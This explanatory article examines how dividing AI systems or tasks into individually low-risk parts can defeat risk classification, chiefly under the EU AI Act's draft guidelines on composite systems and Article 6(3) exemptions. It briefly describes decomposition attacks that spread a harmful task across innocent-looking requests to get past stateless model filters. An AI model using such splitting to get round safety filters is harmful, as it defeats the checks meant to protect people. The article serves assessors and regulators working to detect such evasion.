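# Evading AI risk classification by splitting systems and requests into harmless parts

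## How risk classification works and why splitting can defeat it

Risk classification is used to decide how much regulation or restriction an AI system, or a particular use of one, should face. The people who run a classification scheme define a few categories, called risk tiers, and attach duties to each. A high tier may require testing, documentation and human oversight, while a low tier may require nothing, so a product's tier can greatly affect how much money and effort it requires.

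Every scheme must also choose its unit of classification, the thing it rates. A law such as the European Union's AI Act rates AI systems. Operators of agents, which are language models that act through software tools such as a browser or a mail program, often rate each tool and list those the agent may use. A company that serves a model to the public rates requests, using a filter that allows or blocks what the user has just typed. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) describes a mixture of simple input tests, filters and tool lists as the usual way of assessing agents today.

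People rarely use these units alone. They build composite systems, in which several components serve one purpose, and they pursue tasks that take many requests. If the scheme classifies only the individual pieces, someone can divide a system or task so that each piece falls in a low tier, even though the whole does what the high tier is meant to control.

### The tiers of the EU AI Act

The AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and the European Commission's *AI Act* page describes its four levels of risk. The highest, unacceptable risk, covers nine banned practices, including social scoring and, since 2 December 2026, AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material. High risk covers uses such as sorting CVs, scoring exams and deciding who gets a loan. Limited risk carries transparency duties. The Act leaves minimal or no risk unregulated, according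 to the European Parliament's *AI Act* briefing. A system can be high-risk because its use is listed in Annex III of the Act, or because it is a product, or the safety component of a product, that already needs an outside safety assessment under the laws in Annex I. Most of the high-risk rules do not apply yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), moved their start from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for regulated products. The technical standards that companies need for compliance were late.

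The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) set out two features of the Act that are important for splitting. First, a system's tier depends heavily on its intended purpose, which is the use the provider describes in its instructions, marketing and technical documents. The provider is the party that places the system on the market or puts it into service under its own name, and the deployer is the party that uses it professionally. Second, the provider makes the first assessment itself, under the supervision of national authorities. The party with the most to gain from a low tier therefore describes the system's purpose and rates its risk first. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

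### The failure stated formally

Let $p_1, \dots, p_n$ be the parts, let $f$ be whatever joins them, and let $r$ be the rating. Splitting defeats classification when

$$r(p_i) = \text{low for every } i, \quad \text{but} \quad r(f(p_1, \dots, p_n)) = \text{high}.$$

Every rating here may be correct, since each part may be harmless alone. The danger comes from $f$, which nobody considered when rating the parts.

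Giving a system or request the highest rating found among its parts does not prevent evasion by splitting, because a whole made only of low-rated parts is still rated low. In computer security, *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (Denning, 1976) states this rule for secrecy classes. The class of a result $f(a_1, \dots, a_n)$ is the least upper bound of the classes of its inputs, meaning the lowest class that is at or above all of them. When the classes are ranked in a single order, this is the maximum. *Lattice-Based Access Control Models* (Sandhu, 1993) gives the version with two classes, in which a result is high if any input is high and low otherwise.

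The rule stops a provider from hiding one high-risk component among nine harmless ones. But Denning designed it to keep secret information from leaking into public files. Under the model, if information from $a$ and information from $b$ may each flow to some reader, then the combination of the two may flow there as well. Sandhu calls this a reasonable requirement, and for preventing leaks it probably is. Applied to split systems, however, it assumes that harmless parts always make a harmless whole, which is exactly what splitting can make false.

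Richer labels help a little. Sandhu describes a personnel database in which salary data carry the label {A}, medical data carry {B}, and anything made from both carries {A, B}, which ranks above either. This scheme gives some combinations a higher label, but only if someone has already chosen to label the parts, because two parts with empty labels combine into something with an empty label.

Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, gives the smallest version of this failure for AI capabilities. Two harmless capabilities, $u_1$ and $u_2$, together unlock a forbidden capability, $x$. An agent with only $u_1$ can never reach $x$, nor can an agent with only $u_2$, but the two agents together can. The failure occurs because $x$ requires both capabilities. If every capability needed only one other capability to unlock it, two safe agents could not jointly reach anything that neither could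 reach alone.

Spera acknowledges that the mathematics is old, and security researchers have studied the same pattern for decades as a way of gaining unauthorized privileges. The newer finding is how common the structure is. Of 900 recorded runs from two public benchmarks of tool use, 42.6% contained dependencies of this "both" kind. These were ordinary tasks, so the figure indicates how often combinations matter but doesn't measure how often they are dangerous.

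Franco and Gershenson prove that no list of approved parts can allow every safe combination and exclude every dangerous one. Their proof uses pairs of very simple agents, which can be thought of as senders and receivers. Sender 1 only passes on the number 1, and sender 2 only passes on the number 2. Receiver 1 runs a dangerous program if it gets the number 1 and otherwise stops; receiver 2 does the same with the number 2. Each agent is safe alone, because the senders run nothing and the receivers get no number. Sender 1 with receiver 2 is a safe pair, and so is sender 2 with receiver 1, so the list must contain all four agents to allow both pairs. But it then also allows sender 1 with receiver 1, which together run the dangerous program.

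A cautious list that included only senders would rule out every dangerous pair, but it would also exclude every receiver, even from pairs in which the receiver does no harm. Anyone who rates parts in isolation must either allow some dangerous combinations or reject some harmless ones.

### A payroll example

Suppose a firm lets its analysts ask the payroll database for totals but never for one person's pay. An analyst asks for the total pay of the ten staff in a department and gets 520,000, then asks for the total for nine of them and gets 465,000. The difference, 55,000, is the tenth person's pay.

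In the notation above, $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two totals and $f$ is subtraction. The first total gives an average salary of 52,000 and the second an average of about 51,667, but neither total alone reveals anyone's salary. Both queries satisfy the firm's rule, so it allows them, and the highest-part rule rates the pair as low. Raising the minimum group size does not help, because the totals for 1,000 staff and for 999 of them still differ by one person's salary. Limiting users to totals and averages was once a standard way to protect privacy, but NIST, the US standards institute, now warns that it does not provide strong protection.

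This can happen without anyone planning it. If a firm publishes its total payroll every month and the only change one month is a new employee, anyone can work out that person's salary by subtracting the previous total from the new one.

To catch the subtraction, a check needs a record of the first query when it evaluates the second. A filter on requests to a language model is often a stateless safeguard, which evaluates only the current request. Lecture notes from the University of Waterloo on database security list keeping a query history as a possible control, but warn that it is resource-intensive and fails when users collude. Here, one analyst could ask about the ten and a colleague about the nine.

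### Inference and aggregation in database security

Database researchers named these problems long before language models existed. In a 1996 survey for the US National Computer Security Center, published in *NCSC Technical Report*, Ashby, Jajodia and colleagues distinguish two problems. The inference problem is that users can deduce highly rated information from lower-rated data they are allowed to see, as in the payroll example. The aggregation problem arises when a collection deserves a higher rating than any item in it. The traditional example is an intelligence agency's telephone book, which is secret as a whole even though no single entry is.

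The problems are hard to separate, since most rules about large collections exist to prevent inferences from them. For example, an attacker learns little from one or two broken circuits in a network, but may learn from a full list that the network currently depends on a single connection.

Ashby and colleagues observe that such a leak is "not a result of the penetration of a security mechanism", and this is the point that carries over best to AI. Every check works as its designers intended. An auditor who searches the records for a failed control will not find one, and might easily take that as a good sign.

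The survey also says that the problem is hard to solve when the danger comes from the quantity of information. Good database design can protect a link between different items, such as an employee's name and salary. For large collections of similar items, effective mechanisms were still a research question in 1996, and some researchers thought the policies themselves were unsound. One difficulty is finding the threshold. The US Army treated information about each of its units as unclassified and the complete list of units as classified, but Ashby and colleagues report that it was difficult to get anyone to say how many units a list could contain before it became secret. Another difficulty is that people write such rules without deciding what they want to protect, for example whether a telephone book is secret because of the names, the size of the staff, or the special skills it reveals. Someone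 rating a composite AI system likewise needs to describe the harmful outcome, because otherwise they can't tell whether the parts add up to it.

Researchers often assumed, for simplicity, that a user would reason only from what the database contained. Ashby and colleagues point out that a real adversary also has common sense and outside knowledge. The same is true of an adversary who uses AI models. *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (2024) argues that an adversary can piece sensitive information together even if a filter censors every direct answer. Some of the pieces may come from a different model or from a library.

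### Evasion and ordinary modularity

Some splitting is deliberate. A provider might market one hiring product as several clerical tools to stay out of the high-risk tier, or a user might spread a harmful task over requests that each look innocent, which is called a decomposition attack. But much splitting happens without anyone trying to avoid a rule. For example, one vendor might sell software that reads CVs, another might sell a general scoring engine, and an employer's IT department might connect the two to rank applicants. Spera stresses that the formal failure is "not an artefact of adversarial design", and notes that developers increasingly assemble AI systems from modules. The Army's troop list has equally innocent origins, because officers could hardly run an army if the existence of every unit were secret.

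An assessor often can't tell from the architecture alone whether a system was split to lower its risk rating. It helps to ask why the system is divided where it is. If other customers buy a module on its own, it has a purpose apart from its effect on the rating. A module that only ever runs with the others deserves closer scrutiny. Whether the modules legally count as one system or several depends on the law's rule for split architectures.

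Intent affects blame, penalties and which defenses will work. An employer who has joined two products without thinking about risk tiers will probably answer a questionnaire honestly and accept the higher rating, but a deliberate evader will read the questionnaire first and draw the boundaries between the products to get a lower one. Intent makes no difference to a rejected applicant, because the joined system ranks people the same way in either case.

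### Why rating the parts remains attractive

Despite these problems, regulators and developers have decent reasons to keep rating parts. The first is that rating combinations takes far more work. Ten components need ten ratings, but they can form 1,013 combinations of two or more, and twenty components can form over a million. Most of those combinations will never exist, but someone rating them in advance does not know which ones will. A component's rating can also be reused for each new customer, while a rating for a whole system may lapse as soon as someone adds a tool.

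It also seems unfair to give the developer of a general tool the duties of its riskiest buyer. The developer of a translation module, for example, doesn't know whether a customer will put it in a tourist app or an asylum office. EU lawmakers had a related worry that the older definition of a safety component would make the high-risk tier too broad. The European Union's 2026 amendment states that an AI system does not fulfill a safety function merely because it operates inside a regulated product, and that functions such as user assistance or convenience do not count. Ashby and colleagues describe the same problem in government databases, where rating every item as if it were the whole collection keeps employees from information they need for their work.

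Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, if a provider presents a general-purpose system as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the system's intended purpose includes those uses. The provider can keep the system in a low risk tier only if it states clearly, in all its materials, which uses are excluded.

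## Decide which parts count as one AI system

Under the AI Act, a system's risk tier depends on its intended purpose, but a provider can't state that purpose until it has decided where the system begins and ends. The Act's definition of an AI system covers any machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. Both a single scoring model and a platform containing twenty of them fit this definition, so it doesn't settle where to draw the boundary.

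The most detailed official answer is in paragraphs 75 and 76 of the European Commission's draft classification guidelines. The Act required guidelines by 2 February 2026, but the Commission did not publish its draft until 19 May. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* page lists 23 July 2026 as the end of the public consultation. Secure Privacy (2026), a vendor of compliance software, reports that the Commission plans to adopt the final text by the end of the year. Uuk (2026) mentions no final guidelines among the recent developments listed in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* as of 24 November, so the Commission does not seem to have adopted them by then. The May draft is therefore still the text to work from, though the Commission may change it.

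Even the final version of the guidelines will not be binding. But the German law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, in *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, considers it very likely that national authorities will align their assessments with them, and the law firm Addleshaw Goddard expects the same. A provider that draws the boundary differently should put its reasons in writing.

### From a list of parts to a classification

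The draft's rule for composite systems works out in practice as four steps.

1. List the components, including any that are not AI. The code that joins two scores may be three lines of ordinary arithmetic, which is not an AI system under the Act, but without it the parts would not form a whole. For each component, note who supplies it, what it takes in and where its output goes.
2. State the purpose that the components serve together, in terms specific enough to compare with Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses. "Rank applicants for warehouse jobs" is specific enough, and "support the HR department" is not.
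3. Ask whether the joint outputs materially influence a decision about an individual. According to the Act's recital 53, an output does not do so if it has no impact on the substance, and thereby the outcome, of the decision. It makes no difference whether a person or a machine decides.
4. Classify the combination as one system. If its purpose matches a use in Annex III, the presumption is that the whole is high-risk.

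The provider has to finish this before it sells the system or puts it into service. The test concerns intended use, so the provider can apply it before anyone has used the system.

The blogger p4sc4l describes the kind of workflow that makes the rule necessary. One model retrieves information, another ranks candidates, a third drafts a recommendation and a fourth produces a confidence score. The provider then claims that no single module makes the decision. That may be true, but the models' shared purpose is to recommend candidates, and all four influence a recruiter who reads the recommendation. The ranking model would probably be high-risk on its own, so the rule matters more for the other three, which a provider could otherwise describe as clerical.

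Placing a person between components does not make them separate systems. In the European Commission's view, human involvement cannot change the purpose a provider intends for a system, so it does not affect whether the system falls under Annex III. Two tools that a provider designs to work together are probably still one system, even if a recruiter copies the score from one into the other by hand.

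### What paragraphs 75 and 76 include and leave out

Under paragraph 75, several AI systems count as one when "their combined intended purpose or joint outputs materially influence an individual decision". An assessor can therefore rely on either the purpose or the outputs. A provider can write its documents to show no shared purpose, but it will find it harder to deny that two systems' outputs reach the same recruiter and change who gets an interview.

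Paragraph 77 complicates this by stating that a system can be high-risk under Annex III only if its intended purpose includes a listed use. The most natural way to reconcile the two is that joint outputs help show which parts belong together, and the intended purpose of the whole then decides its risk tier. The Commission does not spell this out, and a court could read the paragraphs differently.

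The phrase "individual decision" also fits some of the uses listed in Annex III better than others. Ranking applicants leads to decisions about particular people, but a divided system that controls the supply of water, gas or electricity could do great harm without making any such decisions. For those uses, an assessor has to rely on a different sentence of paragraph 75, under which components configured for a listed use together form a high-risk system.

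Paragraph 75 also covers agents that coordinate through linked actions, as long as those actions together serve an intended high-risk purpose. Arthur Cox, a law firm, also reads the paragraph as requiring such a purpose. An agent that can search the web, read files and send email is therefore not high-risk merely because it can chain these actions. If a provider sets it up to find candidates, assess their CVs and email the rejections, it is a hiring system, even though none of its tools is specific to hiring.

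Under paragraph 76, a function stays outside the high-risk system if it is "genuinely separable", the provider puts it into service independently, and it does not contribute to the high-risk purpose. A procedural or preparatory function that is linked to the high-risk system may still qualify for the Article 6(3) exemption if it is separable and does not structure or feed outputs that materially influence an individual case.

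A border-control example in the draft shows how one added comparison can make a system high-risk. An automated gate compares a traveller's face with the image stored in the passport's chip. This only verifies that the traveller owns the passport, and verification is outside the high-risk tier. If the gate also compares the same facial data with a criminal database, the European Commission considers this remote biometric identification, which is high-risk. The database search would be high-risk by itself, so the example does not show harmless parts combining into a high-risk system. Still, the provider of the combined gate could not justify a lower classification by describing only the passport check.

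### Reading the purpose from all of the provider's materials

Evidence of a system's purpose includes the instructions, marketing and technical documents named in the Act's definition. When a system has many possible uses, the European Commission also looks at contracts, terms of service and usage policies.

A provider cannot escape the high-risk tier just by excluding high-risk uses in its terms of service. Under paragraph 12, the exclusion fails if the provider's overall presentation, examples or product positioning promotes those uses. Suppose the terms of a document-scoring service forbid its use in hiring, but its home page shows CVs ranked from best to worst. The home page counts as evidence of the service's purpose. If the terms could override that evidence, providers would add a sentence that few customers read just to get a low tier.

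It helps to read the materials for all of a composite system's modules together. Each manual may describe a clerical task. But a price list may offer the modules only as a bundle, an integration guide may explain how to send one module's output to the next, and a customer story may credit the set with faster hiring. The draft does not name these documents, but all seem to fall within the Act's definition.

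The Act defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use outside a system's intended purpose. But if a provider markets a product without limits, its foreseeable high-risk uses count as intended. Asking a chatbot to shortlist applicants can therefore be misuse of one product and intended use of another, depending on which uses each provider ruled out.

### Work that a public authority gives to others

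Some uses in Annex III are high-risk only when the user is a public authority, for example in policing or in deciding on public benefits. An authority could try to avoid the high-risk tier by having a private company run the system, and a vendor could try to do the same by selling only to private companies. To prevent this, Annex III covers systems for use by public authorities "or on their behalf".

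Under paragraphs 79 to 81, a company acts on an authority's behalf if the authority has delegated all or part of an activity to it, or has asked it for support in specific cases. Because the rule covers part of an activity, if a benefits office gave the document checks to one contractor and the eligibility scores to another, both would be acting on its behalf.

A company that acts voluntarily, or to meet its own legal obligations, does not act on behalf of an authority. The European Commission gives the example of an accounting firm that uses AI to detect money laundering because EU law requires it to. The firm's system is not high-risk under the law enforcement heading, even if the police eventually receive the results, because the police did not assign the work. If the police asked the firm to examine a particular suspect's accounts with the same software, the firm would be acting on their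 behalf, and the system would be high-risk if that work matched a use listed for law enforcement.

### When a customer joins parts from different companies

The whole-system rule is easiest to apply when one provider designed all the modules. It is harder to apply to the employer mentioned earlier, whose IT department connects one company's CV reader to another's scoring engine. Neither supplier intended the combined system to rank applicants, so neither has an obvious reason to classify it.

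Article 25 of the Act deals with such changes of role. As the European Commission summarizes it, a distributor, importer, deployer or other third party can take on a provider's obligations by:

- putting its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market, though a contract may allocate the obligations differently;
- substantially modifying a high-risk system that remains high-risk afterwards;
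- changing the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, including a general-purpose one, so that it becomes high-risk.

The employer fits the last description. Secure Privacy describes a simpler version of the same case, in which a company becomes the provider of a high-risk system by using a general-purpose assistant to screen CVs.

Article 25 fits a combination less well, because it refers to changing the purpose of "an AI system", and the employer has built a new system out of two. But the Act's ordinary definition of a provider leads to the same result, because it also covers a party that develops a system, or has one developed, for its own use under its own name. Under that definition, a consultancy hired to connect the parts is the provider if it sells the result as its own product. If it builds the system to order and the employer runs it under the employer's name, the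 employer is probably the provider.

So when no supplier intended the high-risk use, the obligations fall on whoever did. This seems fair, but it can leave the obligations with the party that knows least about the components. Secure Privacy explains that under Article 25(2) the original provider stops being the provider of the changed system, but must cooperate with the new provider and supply the information and reasonable technical access needed for compliance. This duty does not apply if the original provider clearly prohibited turning its product into a high-risk system. An employer that ignores such a prohibition has to document and test a hiring system without help from the companies that made its parts.

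Suppliers have some duties of their own. CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026), from a Brussels think tank, points to Article 25(4), which requires third parties that supply systems, tools, services or components for high-risk systems to agree in writing with the provider on the information and technical access the provider needs. This works well enough when a provider chooses its suppliers in advance and tells them what it is building, but it does little when a customer buys two standard products and then connects them.

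Classification is hardest when nobody intends the high-risk use. A team might use one tool to summarize CVs and another to tidy interview notes, and managers might gradually come to rely on both together when they choose whom to hire. No document lists hiring decisions as the purpose of the combined tools, and it is unclear whether a habit can "modify" an intended purpose under Article 25. The European Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which may settle this. Secure Privacy advises companies to record their actual purpose for each purchased system next to the purpose its vendor documented, and to reconsider the classification whenever the two differ. For a composite system, the record also needs an entry for each connection between products.

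### Where the boundary could run in a hiring platform

The appliedAI Institute, a German organization that trains companies in complying with the Act, describes a hiring platform with four AI components. The institute wrote the example before the Commission published its draft, so the example leaves open which components count as one AI system. The last column below applies paragraphs 75 and 76 to the example.

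| Component | Supplier | Rating alone | Part of one hiring system? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CV screening tool | Platform vendor | High-risk | Yes |
| Video-interview analysis | Another company, through the vendor's platform | High-risk | Yes |
| Assistant that drafts interview notes | The employer itself | Transparency duties | Probably |
| Dashboard that summarizes candidates' feedback | Another vendor | Low risk | Probably not |

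Counting each component separately gives four systems, two of them high-risk. If the whole platform counts as one system, that system is high-risk, and the dashboard falls under duties meant for tools that judge applicants. The draft suggests grouping the components in a way that falls between these two options.

The note-drafting assistant belongs with the high-risk tools because it uses data from both of them. If a candidate's screening result shapes the notes, and the recruiter reads the notes before deciding, the assistant helps the screening result influence the decision. The dashboard shows only how candidates in general felt about their interviews, so it has no role in choosing among them. The case for excluding it is weakest on the requirement that the provider put a separable function into service independently, since this dashboard runs inside the platform. If the vendor changed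 it to show recruiters each candidate's feedback before they decided, it would belong inside the boundary.

The video module, which rates how nervous a candidate looks, may be illegal wherever the system boundary is drawn, so its legality needs checking first. The Act bans emotion recognition in the workplace except for medical or safety reasons, and the European Commission treats inferring emotions from facial expressions as a use of biometric data. The ban does not cover the dashboard if candidates give their feedback in writing, because sentiment analysis of typed text does not use biometric data.

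The boundary also affects who is responsible. If the employer's assistant is a separate system, the employer is the provider of a note-drafting tool with a few transparency duties. If the assistant is part of the hiring system, the employer may have substantially modified a high-risk system by plugging it in, which would make the employer the provider of the modified system. Under the Act, a modification is substantial if the original provider did not plan for it in its conformity assessment and it affects compliance or changes the system's intended purpose. An employer should therefore ask the platform vendor whether its assessment covered this kind of plug-in.

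The appliedAI Institute warns that a company that draws the boundary of an AI system too broadly may apply high-risk requirements to components that do not need them, or take on a provider's duties for tools it only uses. The company may overlook high-risk elements if it draws the boundary too narrowly. The institute recommends documenting and justifying the boundary and checking that contracts allocate responsibilities clearly. This is sensible, although a contract cannot change what counts as one system.

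### Objections to classifying the whole

A provider could argue in court that paragraph 75 goes further than the law. Article 6 classifies AI systems and contains no rule for treating several systems as one, so a non-binding document would be enlarging the high-risk tier. The best reply is that the Act defines an AI system by what it does, not by how it is packaged. A set of modules that takes in applications and produces a ranking meets that definition as a whole. If classification depended on packaging, a provider could avoid most of Annex III by redesigning its software. This reply is stronger when one provider built the set than when a customer assembled it.

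A more practical complaint is that the law is uncertain. In Pinsent Masons' *Guidelines support providers with ‘high-risk’ AI self-assessments*, Wesley Horion, a lawyer at the firm, replies that the draft should make it easier for providers to tell whether their systems are high-risk. He is probably right about system architecture, since providers now know that dividing a product will not help them avoid the classification. But much of the uncertainty is now about what "materially influence" means. Secure Privacy notes that a tool that only ranks applicants has a different effect when there are fifty thousand of them than when there are five. Nobody will read to the bottom of the longer list, so the ranking in effect rejects the people there.

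Secure Privacy reads the guidelines as placing a system in the high-risk tier when there is real doubt about its classification. The European Commission's general principles are milder and suggest that a provider in doubt ask the AI Act service desk or the market surveillance authorities. For a borderline composite system, asking early will probably cost less than rebuilding the product later.

Makers of general tools can object that the rule gives them the duties of their riskiest customers. CERRE partly supports this objection, observing that AI value chains are often far more complex and dynamic than the roles defined in the Act. However, a company can exclude high-risk uses, and a customer who then builds a hiring system becomes the provider. The company loses customers who want those uses, but if it wants their business, it has a weaker claim to be free of the duties that come with it.

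The vagueness of "genuinely separable" is the objection with the least complete answer. Paragraph 76 contains no definition of the term, and most software is separable in the sense that an engineer could disconnect it. The surrounding conditions narrow the meaning, since the function must also stay out of the high-risk purpose. An assessor can turn part of this into an experiment, though the draft does not prescribe one. Let $D(x, C)$ be what the decision-maker receives about case $x$ when the set of components $C$ is running. If

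$$D(x, C) = D(x, C \setminus \{c\})$$

for every case in a good sample, then component $c$ does not appear to affect individual cases. If removing it changes a score, a ranking or the notes that a recruiter reads, the provider will struggle to call it separable.

Removing components one at a time can mislead the assessor when two of them do the same job. Suppose two modules each flag gaps in a candidate's employment, and a flag from either one moves the application to the bottom of the list. Each module looks separable because the other still raises the flag when it is removed, but removing both changes who gets an interview. The assessor should also remove components in groups, starting with those that read the same data or feed the same output.

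## Check whether an exemption survives when the parts are joined

Article 6(3) of the AI Act lets a provider keep a system out of the high-risk tier, even if its purpose matches a use in Annex III, by showing that the system's task is limited. This provision rewards splitting more than any other, because the exemption depends on how much each system does. A single product that reads CVs, removes duplicates, scores applicants and books interviews could not qualify, but if the provider sold the same functions as four products, three of them probably could.

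Providers and deployers gain a lot from an exemption. The European Commission explains in its draft guidelines that, for an exempt system, neither has to meet the obligations in Chapter III of the Act, which include risk management, technical documentation and human oversight. The provider only has to write down its assessment and register the system.

The Commission tries to close this gap in paragraph 90 of the draft. Under it, a module that would be exempt on its own loses the exemption if it belongs to a larger system whose combined purpose or joint outputs materially influence a decision about an individual. To apply the paragraph, an assessor first needs to know which exemption each module would have alone.

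### Four kinds of limited task

To be exempt, a system has to meet only one of the four conditions in Article 6(3), and providers cannot add others. The European Commission interprets the conditions narrowly because they are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights. There is no separate test of whether the system is dangerous, so an exempt system may still pose some risk. But the conditions have to be read together with the opening of Article 6(3), which says that an exempt system must not materially influence the outcome of a decision.

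One exemption covers narrow procedural tasks, such as turning unstructured data into structured data or sorting documents into categories. The European Commission gives the example of a system that sorts school applications by the grade each child is applying for. A system that marks documents as more or less useful, or scores or ranks them, does not qualify because that involves judgment. In a visa example, exempt software may scan an application, file its pages in fixed folders and mark exact duplicates, but it may not hide documents or assess the applicant's credibility.

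A system can also be exempt if it improves the result of work a person has already completed. It may refine that result but not change anyone's rights or legal or economic position. A tool that flags contradictions in a finished report or links each conclusion to its evidence qualifies, but one that checks a decision and proposes a substantially different one does not.

The exemption for detecting decision-making patterns allows a system more influence. The standard example is software that looks for anomalies in how a teacher grades. The teacher must have finished grading, and the software may only compare the grades with earlier ones. It may not work out criteria from past grades and use them to propose new grades. Before changing a grade because of the comparison, a person must properly review the case, including the evidence the teacher considered.

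Preparatory tasks, such as indexing, searching and linking files, come before an assessment. A narrow procedural task may take place during the assessment, but a task can be both. The European Commission would exempt a tool that shows a benefits officer the relevant laws and internal guidelines without analyzing the case, but a tool that recommends a decision on the case would not be exempt.

The preparatory exemption seems the easiest to abuse, because a provider can describe almost every module except the last as preparation. The European Commission's main criteria are the task's role in the decision and its proximity to the final human decision. Proximity is a poor test for a pipeline, because an error in the first module can pass through the rest and reach the recruiter as a low score.

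### The bar on profiling

A system that profiles people can't use the exemption, whichever condition it meets. The Act takes its definition of profiling from EU data protection law, which defines it as automated processing of personal data to evaluate personal aspects of an individual, such as performance at work, reliability or interests. Sorting people by age or height is not necessarily profiling, because it need not involve a prediction or judgment about them. Customs software that estimates the risk of a shipment does not profile people if it evaluates only the goods.

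The European Commission gives two hiring examples that differ mainly in whether the system profiles people. The first system audits past hiring decisions using anonymized records and is exempt because it detects decision patterns. The second also looks for deviations from past decisions, but it is high-risk because it profiles the recruiters who conducted the interviews by evaluating their personal characteristics.

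The bar applies to an AI system, so when several modules count as one system, it covers all of them. Suppose a scorer profiles applicants using data from a CV parser. If the two are a single system, that system performs profiling, and the provider can't exempt the parser. This is the same result as in paragraph 90, but it relies on a prohibition in the Act itself. The modules must still count as one system, however, and when they do is set out only in the non-binding guidelines.

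### Four hiring modules rated alone

Suppose a vendor sells an employer four modules.

The CV parser turns each CV into fields such as employer, dates and degree. The European Commission considers systems exempt if they organize information from CVs into a database that recruiters can search. The Commission calls this a narrow procedural task but cites the lettered point for preparatory tasks. Elsewhere, it treats converting file formats as preparatory. A provider would be wise to explain why both conditions apply.

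The duplicate detector finds people who have applied twice. Recital 53 of the Act lists detecting duplicates as a narrow procedural task, so this module is exempt as well.

The scorer, which gives each applicant a number and ranks them, is high-risk by itself. The European Commission lists a very similar system, which scores applicants' answers and ranks them to decide who is invited to an interview. Scoring people's suitability for a job is also profiling, so the scorer could not be exempt even if it met one of the four conditions.

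The interview scheduler compares calendars, proposes times and sends reminders. The European Commission regards this as purely logistical and exempts it as a narrow procedural task.

If the employer bought only the parser, the duplicate detector and the scheduler, and recruiters read every application themselves, all three exemptions would probably survive. The modules would save the recruiters typing and emails but would not influence whom they hired.

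### What changes when the scorer is added

The parser supplies the scorer's information about an applicant. If it reads "2015–2019" as one year of experience, the applicant's score may fall, and a recruiter who looks only at the ranking will not notice the error. Under paragraph 90, the parser loses its exemption.

An assessor can test how the parser affects the shortlist by having staff enter the data from a sample of CVs by hand, running the scorer on both versions and comparing the results. Removing the parser to see what changes does not work well here, because the scorer can't run without it. If 12 of 400 applicants move on or off the shortlist, the parser's errors changed the result for 3% of them. Finding no changes would not restore the exemption, because the scores would still depend on the parser's output even if it made no errors.

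The duplicate detector's classification depends on what it does with a match. If it merges records before scoring, it may combine two people with the same name and similar careers, and one of them will never get a score. In that case it materially affects individual applicants and is part of the high-risk system. If the scorer processes every record anyway, and the detector only keeps the employer from emailing someone twice, the provider has a good argument that it is separable.

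The scheduler runs after the recruiters have chosen whom to interview, and it sends its output to calendars, not to the scorer. It can therefore keep its exemption under paragraph 76, which covers procedural functions that are genuinely separable and do not feed into the decision. The provider must still document and register the scheduler, because the European Commission treats interview schedulers as exempt systems within Annex III.

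| Module | Rated alone | Joined to the scorer | A fact that would change the joined rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| CV parser | Exempt | High-risk | The scorer reads the original CVs, and the parser only fills a searchable database |
| Duplicate detector | Exempt | High-risk if it merges records before scoring | It only prevents duplicate emails |
| Scorer | High-risk | High-risk | None, as long as it evaluates applicants |
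| Interview scheduler | Exempt | Exempt | It gives out scarce interview slots in order of score |

Paragraph 90 is worded more broadly than these ratings suggest. Taken literally, it would remove the scheduler's exemption too, because the scheduler belongs to a suite that influences hiring. It would also remove the exemption from any part of a complex interconnected system, such as an agentic one, whether or not that part affects a decision. Paragraph 76 would then have almost no effect. It makes more sense to read the two paragraphs together, so that a module loses its exemption only if it helps influence the decision. The European Commission may well revise the text, because paragraph 90 refers to paragraph 72, which is about natural persons, when it evidently means paragraph 75.

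### Small changes that remove an exemption

A provider can lose an exemption by adding a feature that seems minor. If there are 30 people on the shortlist and 20 interview slots, a scheduler that offers slots in order of score decides who misses out. So does one that drops applicants who don't reply within a day. The scheduler in the European Commission's example also collects requests for sign language interpretation or extra time. If it passed these requests to the people or software assessing applicants, it would no longer be purely logistical.

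The parser's database is exempt only while it presents facts. If a search for "project manager" sorts the CVs by how well they fit the job, the database is ranking applicants, even if the vendor still calls it a search tool.

The European Commission gives the example of an AI system that writes a job description from tasks and qualifications chosen by a recruiter. The system is exempt because this is a narrow procedural task. If it also compares applicants' CVs with the description and recommends suitable ones, it is high-risk. It also loses the exemption if it chooses the qualifications itself, because these affect who can get the job.

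A provider might also try to split the scorer into one module that extracts each applicant's years of experience and another that lists the applicant's skills in standard terms. A spreadsheet could then count the skills the employer wants, add the years of experience and sort the applicants. Each module turns unstructured text into structured data, and the spreadsheet is not an AI system because it only follows a formula that a person wrote. An assessor who rated each part alone would find no high-risk AI in a product that ranks job applicants. Under paragraph 90, both modules are high-risk because together they produce the ranking.

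When an employer connects an exempt parser to another company's scorer, the parser vendor's assessment may still be correct for the parser alone, but whoever has become the provider of the combined system needs to assess that system separately.

### What the provider must document and register

Before selling the system or putting it into service, the provider has to document its assessment. The European Commission expects the assessment to contain:

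- the system's intended purpose;
- the reason why the system would otherwise be high-risk under Annex III;
- the condition or conditions in Article 6(3) that apply, and why;
- the reason why the system does not perform profiling.

The provider must keep the document ready for the market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that check products on sale. For a module in a composite system, it would help if the document also stated where the module's output goes and what the module must not be connected to. The Commission's list does not require these details, but an authority can hardly apply paragraph 90 without them. The law firm Skadden's *AI Act Update* (2026) advises companies to review how they map and triage their AI uses in light of the draft, and companies could record the connections between modules in the same map.

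The European Union's *Article 49 Registration* (2024) also requires the provider to register itself and the exempt system in an EU database before the system goes on the market. A vendor that sold the parser, the duplicate detector and the scheduler as separate exempt systems would therefore need an entry for each.

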